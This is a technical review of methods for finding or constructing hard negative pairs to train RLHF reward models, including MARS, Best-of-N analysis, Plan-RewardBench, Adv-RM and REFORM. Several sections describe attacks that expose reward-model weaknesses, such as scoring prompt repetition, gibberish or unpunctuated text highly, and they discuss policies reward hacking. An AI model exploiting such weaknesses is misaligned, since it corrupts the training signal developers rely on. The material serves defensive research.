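*Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to improve reward models by changing the loss. It reports that the vectors for chosen and rejected responses overlap heavily, and adds a contrastive loss on those vectors. The total loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a constant times the contrastive loss.

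The contrastive part needs two versions of each example. Chen and colleagues obtained them with dropout, which randomly switches off a small fraction of the network's activations (here 5%), so that the same response yields two slightly different vectors. They tried two existing methods on these views:

- SimCSE pulls the two views of a response together and pushes them away from the other items in the batch.
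- SwAV assigns each view to a mixture of learned cluster centres, called prototypes, and trains the model to predict one view's assignment from the other view.

Each method also had a "diff" variant, which represented each pair by the difference between its chosen and rejected vectors and contrasted whole pairs with one another.

The SimCSE negatives were the other examples in the batch, not examples selected for difficulty. The loss pushed apart two good answers to unrelated prompts just as it would a good answer and a bad one. SwAV uses no negative examples. The study therefore provides no evidence for hard negative mining, although its title and discussion of discrimination might suggest that it does.

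Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries. They measured accuracy on those two datasets and on two others not used in training. The baseline averaged 64.79% over the four, and the variants averaged between 65.53% and 65.93%. SwAV, the method without negatives, had the highest average. Its largest gain was 2.56 points on WebGPT, one of the datasets not used in training, while it gained only 0.40 points on the Anthropic data.

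Gains this small are hard to attribute to the contrastive loss. The batch size was 16 for the contrastive models and 32 for the others, so the contrastive models made twice as many updates over one epoch. Their ordinary ranking loss also covered the dropout copies, not just the originals. SwAV's accuracy on the Anthropic data also varied with the number of prototypes. It was 74.09% with 20 prototypes and 73.59% with 50, the number the paper states for its main SwAV model. The latter is just below the baseline's 73.69%.

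The policies showed larger differences. Chen and colleagues trained them against each reward model with the reinforcement-learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) and compared their responses mainly with GPT-4. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the SimCSE policy beat the policy trained with the ordinary reward model 66 times, tied 27 times and lost 7 times. The SwAV policy won 9, tied 86 and lost 5. On helpfulness, about half the comparisons were ties, and every variant won more often than it lost. On summaries, SwAV-diff had the widest margin, winning 62% and losing 33%, and SimCSE-diff had the narrowest, winning 46% and losing 42%.

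The four policies also beat the ordinary PPO policy on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts where a language model judges the answers. They scored 54.1 to 56.8, where 50 means parity. Their answers were also longer, averaging 362 to 395 tokens against 338 for the ordinary policy. Length can sway a language-model judge, so it may account for some of their advantage.

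## Selecting hard negatives from existing responses

Changing the loss alters how much a model learns from the close pairs it already has. Hard negative mining finds more of them, by searching a pool of existing or cheaply sampled responses for ones that the current reward model scores too highly. The procedure resembles the rounds that Gillick and colleagues used for entity linking, with a verification step added because most prompts have more than one good answer:

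1. Sample a set of candidate responses for each prompt, alongside a chosen response.
2. Score every candidate with the current reward model.
3. Verify which candidates really are worse than the chosen response, using a known answer, a unit test, a human or a stronger judge, and discard the others.
4. Select rejected responses from the verified candidates by a fixed rule.
5. Retrain the reward model on the selected pairs mixed with ordinary ones.
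6. Score again with the retrained model, and stop once a round turns up few new errors.

A simple rule for step 4 takes the highest-scoring verified candidate. If $V(x)$ is the set of verified candidates for prompt $x$, and $r_t$ is the reward model after $t$ rounds, then

$$y_r = \arg\max_{y \in V(x)} r_t(x, y)$$

The chosen response's score is the same in every comparison, so this rule finds the smallest margin, which is negative if the model misranks any pair. Without step 3, this rule would pick more and more false negatives as the reward model improved.

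### Convincing wrong solutions

Step 3 takes almost no work when a problem has a known answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI took advantage of this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a maths solution instead of the whole response. Many wrong solutions contain an obvious mistake that the model already detects, so paying people to label them is poor value. The team instead showed labellers "convincing" wrong solutions, which reached an incorrect final answer but received a high score from the current model. The high score means that the model misjudged at least one step.

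Lightman and colleagues measured the benefit in a smaller experiment, using a large reward model instead of humans to label the solutions. A small selector model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The wrong solutions it scored highest made up 80% of each training set, and the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions, right or wrong, made up the other 20%. By comparing the slopes of the fitted performance curves, they estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. The figure is a poor forecast for a reward model trained on chat, because it comes from machine labels, problems with checkable answers, and a process reward model, which learns from labelled steps rather than preference pairs.

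The same experiment also bears on how large the pool should be and how often to retrain the scoring model. The largest selected training set, with 200 of the 1,000 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than expected from the trend. Lightman and colleagues' best explanation was that selecting a fifth of the pool left too little variety. They also tried retraining the scoring model between rounds, but ran into an instability they could not diagnose and got no better results than with a fixed one. However, a fixed scoring model keeps returning errors that the main model has already stopped making.

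The 20% share guards against a training set made up almost entirely of wrong answers. Gillick and colleagues also kept random negatives in the mixture. A reward model trained only on near misses is never trained to reject nonsense, and a policy under reinforcement learning may well produce nonsense if the reward model scores it highly.

Developers can also obtain hard negatives by filtering the pool of candidates, without any scoring model. *SemOPT* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward model that judges code translating a word problem into a form an optimization solver can handle. Each training pair contains one correct and one incorrect program for the same problem. The incorrect programs run and return a value but misstate the problem, so learning to recognise code that crashes doesn't help the reward model.

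### Why near ties are informative

The usual argument for choosing pairs with a small margin comes from the statistics of logistic models. Suppose an annotator is about to judge a pair and will prefer response A with probability $p = \sigma(m)$. The Fisher information that the judgement gives about the margin $m$ is the expected square of the derivative of its log-probability. That derivative is $1-p$ if A wins and $-p$ if A loses, so

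$$I(m) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Each judgement gives information of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ (a tied pair), 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. One judgement on a tied pair gives as much information as nearly three at $p = 0.9$ or about 25 at $p = 0.99$. With 100 independent judgements, the standard error of the estimated margin is about 0.20 for the tied pair and 0.33 at $p = 0.9$.

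This comparison assumes that the model's $p$ matches the rate at which annotators prefer A. If the model puts a pair at 0.5 only because it failed to detect an error that every annotator would notice, the formula describes the wrong distribution of labels. The comparison also assumes that judgements are independent and take equal effort, although people may take longer over close pairs. The distance between the two responses' representations must also be the same for every pair, because information about the score layer grows with the square of that distance.

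More importantly, the argument is about choosing which pairs to label, whereas mining often uses pairs that already have labels. Suppose the model assigns $p = 0.1$ to the response that annotators chose. Before labelling, the pair's expected information was only 0.09. Once it is labelled, the prediction error is 0.9, against 0.5 for a tie, so the misranked pair has a much larger effect on the model's update. A team with a labelling budget therefore has reason to look for near ties, but if trustworthy labels already exist, the misranked pairs deserve attention first.

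Work on active selection for reward models has moved away from choosing only near ties. Shen and colleagues recommended pairs that cover many directions and concluded that pairs with moderate reward differences are the most worth labelling. They also found that comparing responses to different prompts, which is unusual in preference data, made labelling more efficient.

### MARS: more copies of ambiguous pairs

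Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, apply the near-tie argument to pairs that already have labels. Their method does not collect new judgements. It paraphrases the responses in existing pairs and gives more paraphrases to pairs with a small margin. At the start of each epoch (one pass of training), the current reward model computes every pair's margin $m_i$, and the pair receives a share of the paraphrasing budget equal to

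$$q_i = \frac{e^{-\tau |m_i|}}{\sum_j e^{-\tau |m_j|}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the budget concentrates on small margins. A separate language model then paraphrases both the chosen and the rejected response. With two paraphrases of each, there are three versions of the chosen response and three of the rejected one, which makes nine pairs where there was one. The new pairs join the training set, the reward model trains on all of it, and the next epoch starts with fresh margins.

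The formula uses the absolute margin, so a pair that the model misranks badly counts as easy and gets few paraphrases, even though the paper describes the method as aimed at the model's failures. The published setting, $\tau = 0.1$, also favors pairs with small absolute margins only slightly. The four answers to the heart question had margins of 0.1, −1.1, 1.4 and 2.5, so a budget of eight paraphrases would split between them as 2.2, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.8 at that setting, and as 4.6, 1.7, 1.3 and 0.4 at $\tau = 1$. Unless the margins in the experiments were much wider than these, MARS spread its budget almost evenly.

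The theoretical case concerns the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. For a linear reward model, each pair's contribution to the curvature equals its Fisher information about the weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare the original pairs with a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ is original and the rest is augmented. They assume that every original pair has a margin of at least $\gamma_{org}$ in size and every augmented pair a margin of at most $\gamma_{aug}$, which is smaller. They also assume that the augmented pairs cover each direction in the representation at least $\beta$ times as well as the original pairs do. Then the mixture's curvature in every direction is at least

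$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\,\frac{c(\gamma_{aug})}{c(\gamma_{org})}, \qquad c(m) = \sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$$

times that of the original data. With margins of 2 and 0.5, the ratio of the two $c$ values is 2.24. If half the data is augmented and $\beta = 1$, curvature rises by at least 62%. If $\beta = 0.4$, the factor is 0.95, and the theorem no longer guarantees any increase.

The first assumption fails in MARS itself, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, because the low-margin pairs it paraphrases come from the original data. More curvature also does not necessarily mean more information. The Fisher calculation counts independent judgements, but nine paraphrased pairs all inherit one human label, so if that label is wrong, all nine are wrong. The copies may still teach the model to ignore wording, but that is not the benefit the theorem describes.

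The paper tests the curvature claim on 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, sorted into five groups by margin size. Groups with smaller margins had a higher average $p(1-p)$, which is true by definition. They also had more curvature in their weakest direction, which is better support for the theory because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

In their main experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text encoder, on 1,000 pairs from each of three preference datasets, with a budget of 2,000 paraphrases per round. They compared MARS with training without augmentation, uniform augmentation (the same paraphrasing for every pair) and West-of-N, a 2024 method by Pace and colleagues that samples N responses and pairs the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring ones. MARS had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs for all three datasets.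 It also had the highest ratio of average margin to the spread of margins.

They then trained two small policies with PPO against the reward models and had a 3-billion-parameter language model compare the responses. The cells show the MARS policy's win and loss percentages.

| Policy | Preference data | Against West-of-N | Against uniform augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Anthropic helpfulness | 52:48 | 51:49 |
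| TinyLlama-1.1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 54:46 | 58:42 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | UltraFeedback | 55:45 | 51:49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Anthropic helpfulness | 62:38 | 52:48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 52:48 | 53:47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | UltraFeedback | 54:46 | 52:48 |

MARS wins all twelve comparisons, but only those with uniform augmentation isolate the effect of selecting by margin. In those, its win rate averages 52.8%, with one result of 58% and five between 51% and 53%. The table has no error bars. Even with 500 decided comparisons per cell, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, so most of these results would individually be within noise. One would also expect a small effect because $\tau = 0.1$ spreads the budget almost evenly.

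A revised version of *MARS* (2026) still prioritizes low-margin pairs but adds semantic distance as a second criterion, to increase the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. The theorem suggests why margin alone was not enough. Two responses can have a small margin because their text is nearly the same, and paraphrasing them adds pairs with short difference vectors, which add little to the coverage that the factor $\beta$ measures. The revision reports gains over baselines on several reward-model backbones and on benchmarks including RewardBench. *APLOT* (2025) combines the same two signals in the loss, where semantic similarity and the predicted score difference together set the margin the model must reach on each pair.

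### What best-versus-worst pairs teach

West-of-N does the opposite of hard negative mining, but it also improves reward models. Many developers build preference data in a similar way, by sampling N responses to a prompt and having a judge pick the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst of the N or one drawn at random from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what a reward model learns from each kind of pair.

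Their cleanest results are for a version in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw. The best possible score under the Bradley-Terry loss is then the logarithm of how much more often a response turns up as chosen than as rejected. Let $F$ be a response's quantile, the fraction of the policy's responses that are no better than it. When each individual response is rare, the formulas of Pukdee and colleagues reduce to

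$$r_{\text{random}} \approx (N-1)\log F, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} \approx (N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$$

plus a constant for each prompt. Both scores rise with $F$, so both rank responses correctly. They space them very differently, though. With $N = 8$, the random version puts the 90th-percentile response 4.1 above the median one, but the 99th-percentile response only 0.67 above the 90th. Very good and good responses both nearly always beat a random opponent, so those comparisons hardly separate them. In the best-versus-worst version, the two gaps are 15.4 and 16.8.

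The scores also depend only on rank, so the best-versus-worst target would spread the top tenth of responses far apart even if they were all about equally good. Pukdee and colleagues derive from this a between-mass principle, that the learned margin between two responses grows with the share of the sampling distribution between them. A developer who needs the model to separate two kinds of response should therefore sample more responses of intermediate quality.

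When the chosen and rejected responses come from the same N samples, as they do in practice, no exact formula exists. The better response is then always the chosen one, so a model with no limit on its scores could keep lowering the loss by widening every margin. For models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues proved that the result approaches the formulas as N grows. The error shrinks roughly as $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is picked at random and exponentially when it is the worst of the samples.

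A larger N also changes which comparisons the data contain. If no two responses tie, the average quantile gap between the chosen and rejected responses is as follows.

| N | Best vs worst | Best vs random | Best vs runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

With 64 samples, best-versus-worst pairs compare the top of the distribution with the very bottom, and responses in the middle almost never appear. Pukdee and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between margin and connectivity. Connectivity measures how well the observed comparisons link the responses the model will later have to compare. Wide margins make each label more decisive, but poor connectivity leaves some of those responses unlinked. They recommend many samples when labels are scarce, and fewer when labels are plentiful and generating responses is the main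 cost. Their analysis assumes a judge that always identifies the best response. This assumption favours many samples, because a real judge picking the best of 64 will often be choosing between near equals.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tested the role of connectivity on real data. It trained four models, each a linear score layer on fixed vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset for each, and tested them all on the same UltraFeedback prompts. Connectivity to the test data helped explain differences in accuracy that margins alone did not.

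### Close in form, reliably worse in quality

The information argument favours pairs with a small margin as predicted by the current model, and the Best-of-N analysis favours pairs with a large true margin, so the two don't conflict. If a pair has a large true margin but a small or negative predicted one, its label is reliable and training on it corrects a real error. If both margins are small, the label may be close to random.

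In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues found that quality measures for policy training data can contradict each other on the same preference pair. Some measures use an explicit margin, taken from a reward model's scores, and others use an implicit margin, taken from the policy's own log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues propose a measure called alignment potential that combines the two margins.

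*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles the problem with a rule that requires evidence of a true gap before looking for closeness. The task is to rewrite a web page so that AI answer engines cite it more. A candidate is any combination of 15 rewriting strategies, such as adding quotations or statistics. For each page, a search procedure tries up to 50 combinations. It rewrites the page once per combination, runs the answer engine five times on the result, and records the mean visibility score and its standard error.

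The chosen combination is the one with the highest mean, as long as it significantly beats leaving the page alone. A candidate qualifies for rejection only if

$$t = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_i}{\sqrt{SE_c^2 + SE_i^2}} > 1.860$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_i$ are the means of the chosen combination and the candidate. The threshold matches a one-tailed test at the 5% level with eight degrees of freedom, as for two sets of five runs. Among the candidates that pass, the rule takes the one that differs from the chosen combination in the fewest strategies, and breaks ties by the smallest $t$. If nothing passes, the page contributes no pair.

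In an invented case, the chosen combination has a mean of 30.0 and a standard error of 0.8.

| Candidate | Strategies changed | Mean | Standard error | $t$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 29.2 | 0.7 | 0.75 | not reliably worse |
| B | 2 | 27.0 | 0.9 | 2.49 | selected |
| C | 2 | 25.5 | 0.8 | 3.98 | qualifies, loses the tie-break |
| D | 7 | 27.7 | 0.6 | 2.30 | qualifies, but less similar |

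Selecting for closeness alone would have given A, which may be just as good as the chosen combination. Selecting the worst result would have given C. Selecting the smallest significant gap would have given D, which differs in so many strategies that it would be hard to tell from the pair which ones mattered.

The test is more lenient than its 5% level suggests. The chosen combination has the highest of up to 50 noisy means, so luck has probably inflated its score, and dozens of tests at that level will let through some candidates that are equally good. Because the rule then favors the closest candidate, an equally good one that passes by luck has a good chance of being selected. A stricter threshold, or a fresh set of runs for the chosen combination, would help.

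Sourirajan and colleagues used these pairs to train a small language model with DPO, so their results are for a policy rather than a reward model. On the standard test set, with gpt-oss-120b as the answer engine, the trained model reached a visibility score of 32.6, against 28.0 for the strongest earlier method. The search, the reasoning text added to each pair, the training and the mining rule all contributed to that gain. To use the rule for a reward model, a developer would need several judgements of each response, from different annotators or repeated calls to a judge, and a measure of distance between responses to replace the count of changed strategies.

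### Weighting pairs by their value for a target task

All these rules estimate a pair's usefulness from its difficulty. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, measure usefulness directly, by how much each training pair lowers the loss on a small, trusted target dataset. Each pair $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ in the Bradley-Terry loss, and the method adjusts the weights to improve the trained model's performance on the target.

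A single training step shows how this works. If the step size is $\eta$, pair $i$ has gradient $g_i$, and the target loss after the step is $L'$, then

$$\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i} = -\eta \, \nabla L' \cdot g_i$$

Raising a pair's weight helps when its gradient points the same way as the target's. A mislabelled hard pair has a large gradient that will often point the other way, so its weight falls, whereas a rule based on misranking would select it. An easy pair can also gain weight if training on it improves performance on the target.

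Driss and colleagues divide a full training run into between 1 and 20 long segments and differentiate through each one. They found that shrinking the segments to about a single step made the method significantly worse. Instead of learning a separate weight for every pair, they can compute each weight from a fixed vector representation of the pair, which also lets them weight data collected later. Weights learned with a small model can transfer to a much larger one.

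The main comparison used a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model trained on 155,577 human preferences from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The goal was to predict preferences on maths, science and coding, with 6,796 examples used to set the weights and another 6,796 for testing. The weighted model reached a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best alternative, which estimated each pair's contribution and kept only the top-scoring pairs. Weighting cut the loss by 15% compared with ordinary training, which puts the unweighted model at about 0.68. Always predicting even odds would give a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model's probabilities were barely more useful than even odds on these subjects.

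None of the methods in that comparison selected pairs by difficulty, so it does not show whether value weighting beats hard negative mining. Mining needs a way to verify, for each prompt, that candidates are worse, whereas weighting needs thousands of trustworthy examples from the domain where the reward model will be used. Weighting also inherits any flaws in those examples. For example, if their labels favour long answers, the weights will favour training pairs that teach a preference for length.

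## Writing hard negatives by editing or by attacking the reward model

Mining can only find errors that already appear in the response pool. If one response in 1,000 makes a particular mistake convincingly, sampling 16 responses for each of 10,000 prompts would yield roughly 160 examples, and only about 1.6% of prompts would have one. Reinforcement learning makes this limitation worse, because the policy changes during training and may start to produce responses unlike any in the pool.

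Developers can make the missing negatives instead. They can damage a good response using a fixed rule, have a language model make one small edit that worsens it, or search for poor responses that the current reward model scores highly.

### One correct answer and its negatives

Take the prompt "A shop takes 20% off a £50 jacket, then another 10% off at the till. What do I pay?"

| Version | Response |
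|---|---|
| Correct | You pay £36. The first discount brings the price from £50 to £40, and the second takes 10% off the £40, which is another £4. |
| Damaged by a rule | You pay £46. The first discount brings the price from £50 to £40, and the second takes 10% off the £40, which is another £4. |
| Minimal edit | You pay £35. The first discount brings the price from £50 to £40, and the second takes 10% off the £50, which is another £5. |

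The rule replaced one number, which made the result wrong, but the working still leads to £36. A reward model can therefore reject the response for contradicting itself without learning anything about discounts. The minimal edit takes the second discount off the original price and carries that mistake through. It differs from the correct version by three digits and has the same length and tone. A training set that contained only this mistake would still offer a shortcut. The mistake amounts to adding the two percentages together, which always gives too low a price, so the model could learn to prefer the higher answer. The set would also need errors that make the price too high.

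A search doesn't start from the correct answer, so it might return the question repeated word for word if the reward model scores that highly. A person could easily tell this from the correct answer, so the pair is hard only because the model misranks it, whereas an edited answer is hard because its wording is so close to the correct one.

| Method | What stays fixed | Evidence that the result is worse | Main cost |
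|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based damage | Everything outside the altered span | The original was right, and the rule alters something the answer depends on | Writing and testing the rules |
| Minimal edit | Length, tone and all content but one point | The instruction to the editing model, then a separate check | Model calls for editing and checking |
| Search | Only the prompt | Indirect, such as a low score from a second reward model | Running an attack on each new reward model |

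A rule-based edit doesn't show that the new answer is worse if the altered detail does not matter. A rule that changed the jacket to a coat would leave the answer just as good. Rules take very little compute, though. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which applies them to image captions, built 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds on one processor core.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives minimal edits a causal interpretation. The ideal negative is the response that would have resulted if one aspect of its quality had been worse and everything else about how it was produced had been the same. Nobody can produce that counterfactual exactly, so the method uses a language model to degrade the chosen aspect while changing as little else as possible. The editing model may still change more than the developer asked, and it can leave traces of its own style in the rejected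 response.

### Natural, rule-based and minimally edited negatives in Plan-RewardBench

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of edit to build Plan-RewardBench, a test of reward models and other evaluators. It has 1,171 pairs of trajectories, which are full records of an AI agent's work on a task, including the messages between user and agent, the tool calls and their results. Both trajectories in a pair have the same task and tools. The tasks involve refusing unsafe requests, recognising that no available tool is suitable, planning, and recovering from tool errors.

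Natural runs by several language models make up 70% of the trajectories and include mistakes that the models made unprompted. Rules produce 8%, for example by dropping the user's budget limit, substituting a similar item for the one requested, introducing an arithmetic mistake, or having the agent repeat a failed tool call unchanged. A language model produces the other 22% by editing the highest-scoring trajectories. It changes one thing in the agent's text, for example by reviving a constraint that the user has since replaced, but doesn't alter the recorded tool calls or outputs.

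When a minimal edit leaves the tool record intact, later checks can compare the edited text with that record. Such edits can't produce examples of an agent calling the wrong tool, because that mistake would change the record. Those examples have to come from natural runs or rules.

Wang and colleagues discard an edited trajectory if it contradicts the tool outputs in an unintended way, changes the user's request, or has formatting or length differences that would make the pair trivial. Judges then score the candidates, and a separate comparison of the two trajectories must confirm which is better. In most groups of pairs, the average lengths are close. In the hardest planning group, chosen trajectories average 6,523 tokens and rejected ones 6,554. In the safety pairs, however, chosen trajectories average 1,219 tokens and rejected ones 2,233, so a reward model could score better on those pairs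 by preferring short trajectories.

The checking costs more than the editing. With $S$ tasks, $N$ candidates per task, $J$ judges per candidate, $P$ pairs per task and $J_{post}$ judges for the final comparison, the number of judge calls is approximately

$$S \cdot N \cdot J + S \cdot P \cdot J_{post}$$

For 1,000 tasks, judging takes 40,000 calls if three judges assess each of 12 candidates per task and one final judge assesses four pairs. If two of the 12 candidates are minimal edits, writing those edits takes about 2,000 calls.

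The best of the 21 evaluators ranked an average of 70.0% of pairs correctly across seven groups, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows four of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Average | Hard multi-turn planning (73 pairs) | Error recovery (361 pairs) | Safety (51 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, a general model as judge | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5, a general model as judge | 68.5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 |
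| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model | 69.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model | 65.9 | 61.4 | 65.1 | 53.9 |

The Skywork model ranked chat responses well on RewardBench 2, but this ability carried over poorly to judging agents' mistakes. With 51 safety pairs, the standard error near chance is about 7 points, so neither reward model's safety score is clearly better than guessing. GPT-5's score of 45.8 on hard planning is also consistent with guessing.

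Wang and colleagues describe several recurring mistakes. Evaluators rewarded agents for completing the original plan after the user had changed it, preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls, and treated an identical retry of a failed call as a recovery. A developer could write rules for all of these mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also used some of the evaluators to pick the best of four runs on a separate function-calling test. Random choice scored 49.3, and a perfect selector would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, about half of the possible gain, and a Skywork-Reward-V2 model reached 52.1, about a quarter. So the benchmark measures something useful for selection. But they trained no reward model on their negatives and did not report accuracy separately for natural, rule-based and edited negatives, so it is still unknown whether training on edited errors would help a model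 detect natural ones.

### Searching for overrated responses with Adv-RM

Editing requires the developer to decide in advance which errors matter. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a language model, the attacker, to find responses that a reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to identify suspicious scores. Let $r_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack and $r_2$ the score from the second one, both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to maximise

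$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad r_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score that $r_1$ gives to ordinary responses to the prompt. Responses below that threshold earn a heavy penalty. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. An invented case shows why it should be well above 1.

| Response | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_1 - r_2$ | $r_1 - 10\,r_2$ |
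|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, above average on both models | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Poor answer, above average only on the attacked model | 0.8 | −2.5 | 3.3 | 25.8 |

An unweighted difference would favour the good answer, because the two models score it differently. The larger weight pushes the attacker towards responses that the second model scores very low. In a simulation where a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, the full method succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts, meaning that the attacked model scored the response above average while the gold model scored it far below ordinary responses. With equal weights, the success rate fell to 16.4%, and without the threshold on $r_1$ it fell to zero.

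Disagreement was informative about quality only when it was extreme. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 among the attacker's responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. Adv-RM therefore keeps a response only if its disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

Labels based on disagreement between reward models are less reliable than labels based on a known answer. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked three public reward models, human annotators judged the attack successful for 100%, 83% and 79% of the 50 pairs they examined for each model. In the remaining cases, the annotators preferred the attacker's response or saw no clear difference. If those rates held for training pairs, up to 21% of the new labels could be wrong or arbitrary.

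The weaknesses differed by model. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to responses without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, so negatives from an attack on one model may be of little use for another.

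To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each overrated response with an ordinary response with an above-average score. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, retrain the reward model from scratch, and attack it again. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the final policy worse, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the attacker's responses.

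The main benefit came in later reinforcement learning, where an 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving, according to separate judges, for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulation, the policy's best gold score rose only slightly, so Adv-RM mostly delayed reward hacking. The complete process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF.

RRM, which takes less compute, was also quite effective. It adds comparisons that use responses to other prompts as negatives. These negatives are easy, but apparently they can still help keep a policy from exploiting the reward model. Training with Adv-RM was more stable, and the two methods could be combined.

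Adv-RM raised the average RewardBench score from 83.3 to 84.0. Chat Hard rose from 61.2 to 64.0, a gain of 13 pairs out of 456, while Chat fell from 97.2 to 96.1. Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so these scores are not an independent test.

The robustness result is weak evidence about unfamiliar errors, because the test uses the same kind of attack that produced the training pairs. The new search can find new errors, but only where the two reward models disagree. Adv-RM misses responses that both models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Reinforcement learning is a better test because it trains the policy to score highly whether or not the two models disagree. Training stayed stable for longer, which suggests that the added pairs also protect against some errors they don't contain.

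Other work with attacks supports the same conclusion. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies drifted less from their starting point when they were trained against reward models that had undergone several kinds of adversarial training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence of transfer. A detector trained on exploits in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. However, the detector is a separate model that lowers the reward for suspicious responses, so the result doesn't show that a reward model retrained on the same exploits would generalise as well.

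### Steering generation with the reward model: REFORM

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid training an attacker by reinforcement learning. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to choose each token as a response is being written. To make a negative, they start with a policy trained on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each position $i$, they take the policy's five most probable next tokens and choose the token $v$ that maximises

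$$r(x, [y_{<i}, v]) + \alpha \log \pi_{-}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $\pi_{-}$ is the policy trained on reversed labels, and $\alpha$ controls how much fluency counts. The output should be a bad response with a high score. REFORM also uses a similar procedure with an ordinary policy to find good responses with low scores, so it corrects errors on chosen responses too.

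The method relies on the policy to make the negative bad, but steering could make this less reliable by pushing the text towards something better. The reward model's scores are also only a rough guide during writing, because the model was trained on complete responses. Allowing ten candidate tokens instead of five exposed more errors but made the text less readable.

REFORM creates these variants for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, the opposite of selecting pairs with a small or negative margin. Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier evidence that low-loss pairs strongly influence training. These pairs are also likely to be labeled correctly, which makes them a better starting point for new comparisons. A bad variant qualifies only if it outscores the original chosen response, and a good variant only if it scores below the original rejected one.

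Pathmanathan and Huang added the variants to the original data and retrained Mistral 7B reward models from scratch. The Anthropic training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, almost exactly two new pairs for every selected one. This ratio is hard to reconcile with a filter that discards unsuccessful variants.

| Test data | Ordinary reward model | REFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 63.28% | 62.69% |
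| PKU BeaverTails, a safety dataset | 68.75% | 67.01% |

Each test set had 512 pairs, so the declines amount to about three and nine pairs. They are within noise, although both suggest a small loss of ordinary accuracy. Mixing the new pairs with the original data was essential. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, accuracy on the PKU data fell to 51.51%, barely above chance.

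The REFORM paper tested robustness by padding the chosen test responses, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. On average, REFORM models lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary reward models or RRM, which used about eight times the original amount of data, though REFORM did slightly worse on capitalisation.

These alterations were only partly new to the model, because Pathmanathan and Huang found padding, odd capitalisation and misspelling among the errors the search discovered without being instructed to produce them. The test also contains no factual or logical mistakes like the one in the jacket example. The results show that the model is more tolerant of untidy text, and they argue that readability should come mainly from the base policy.

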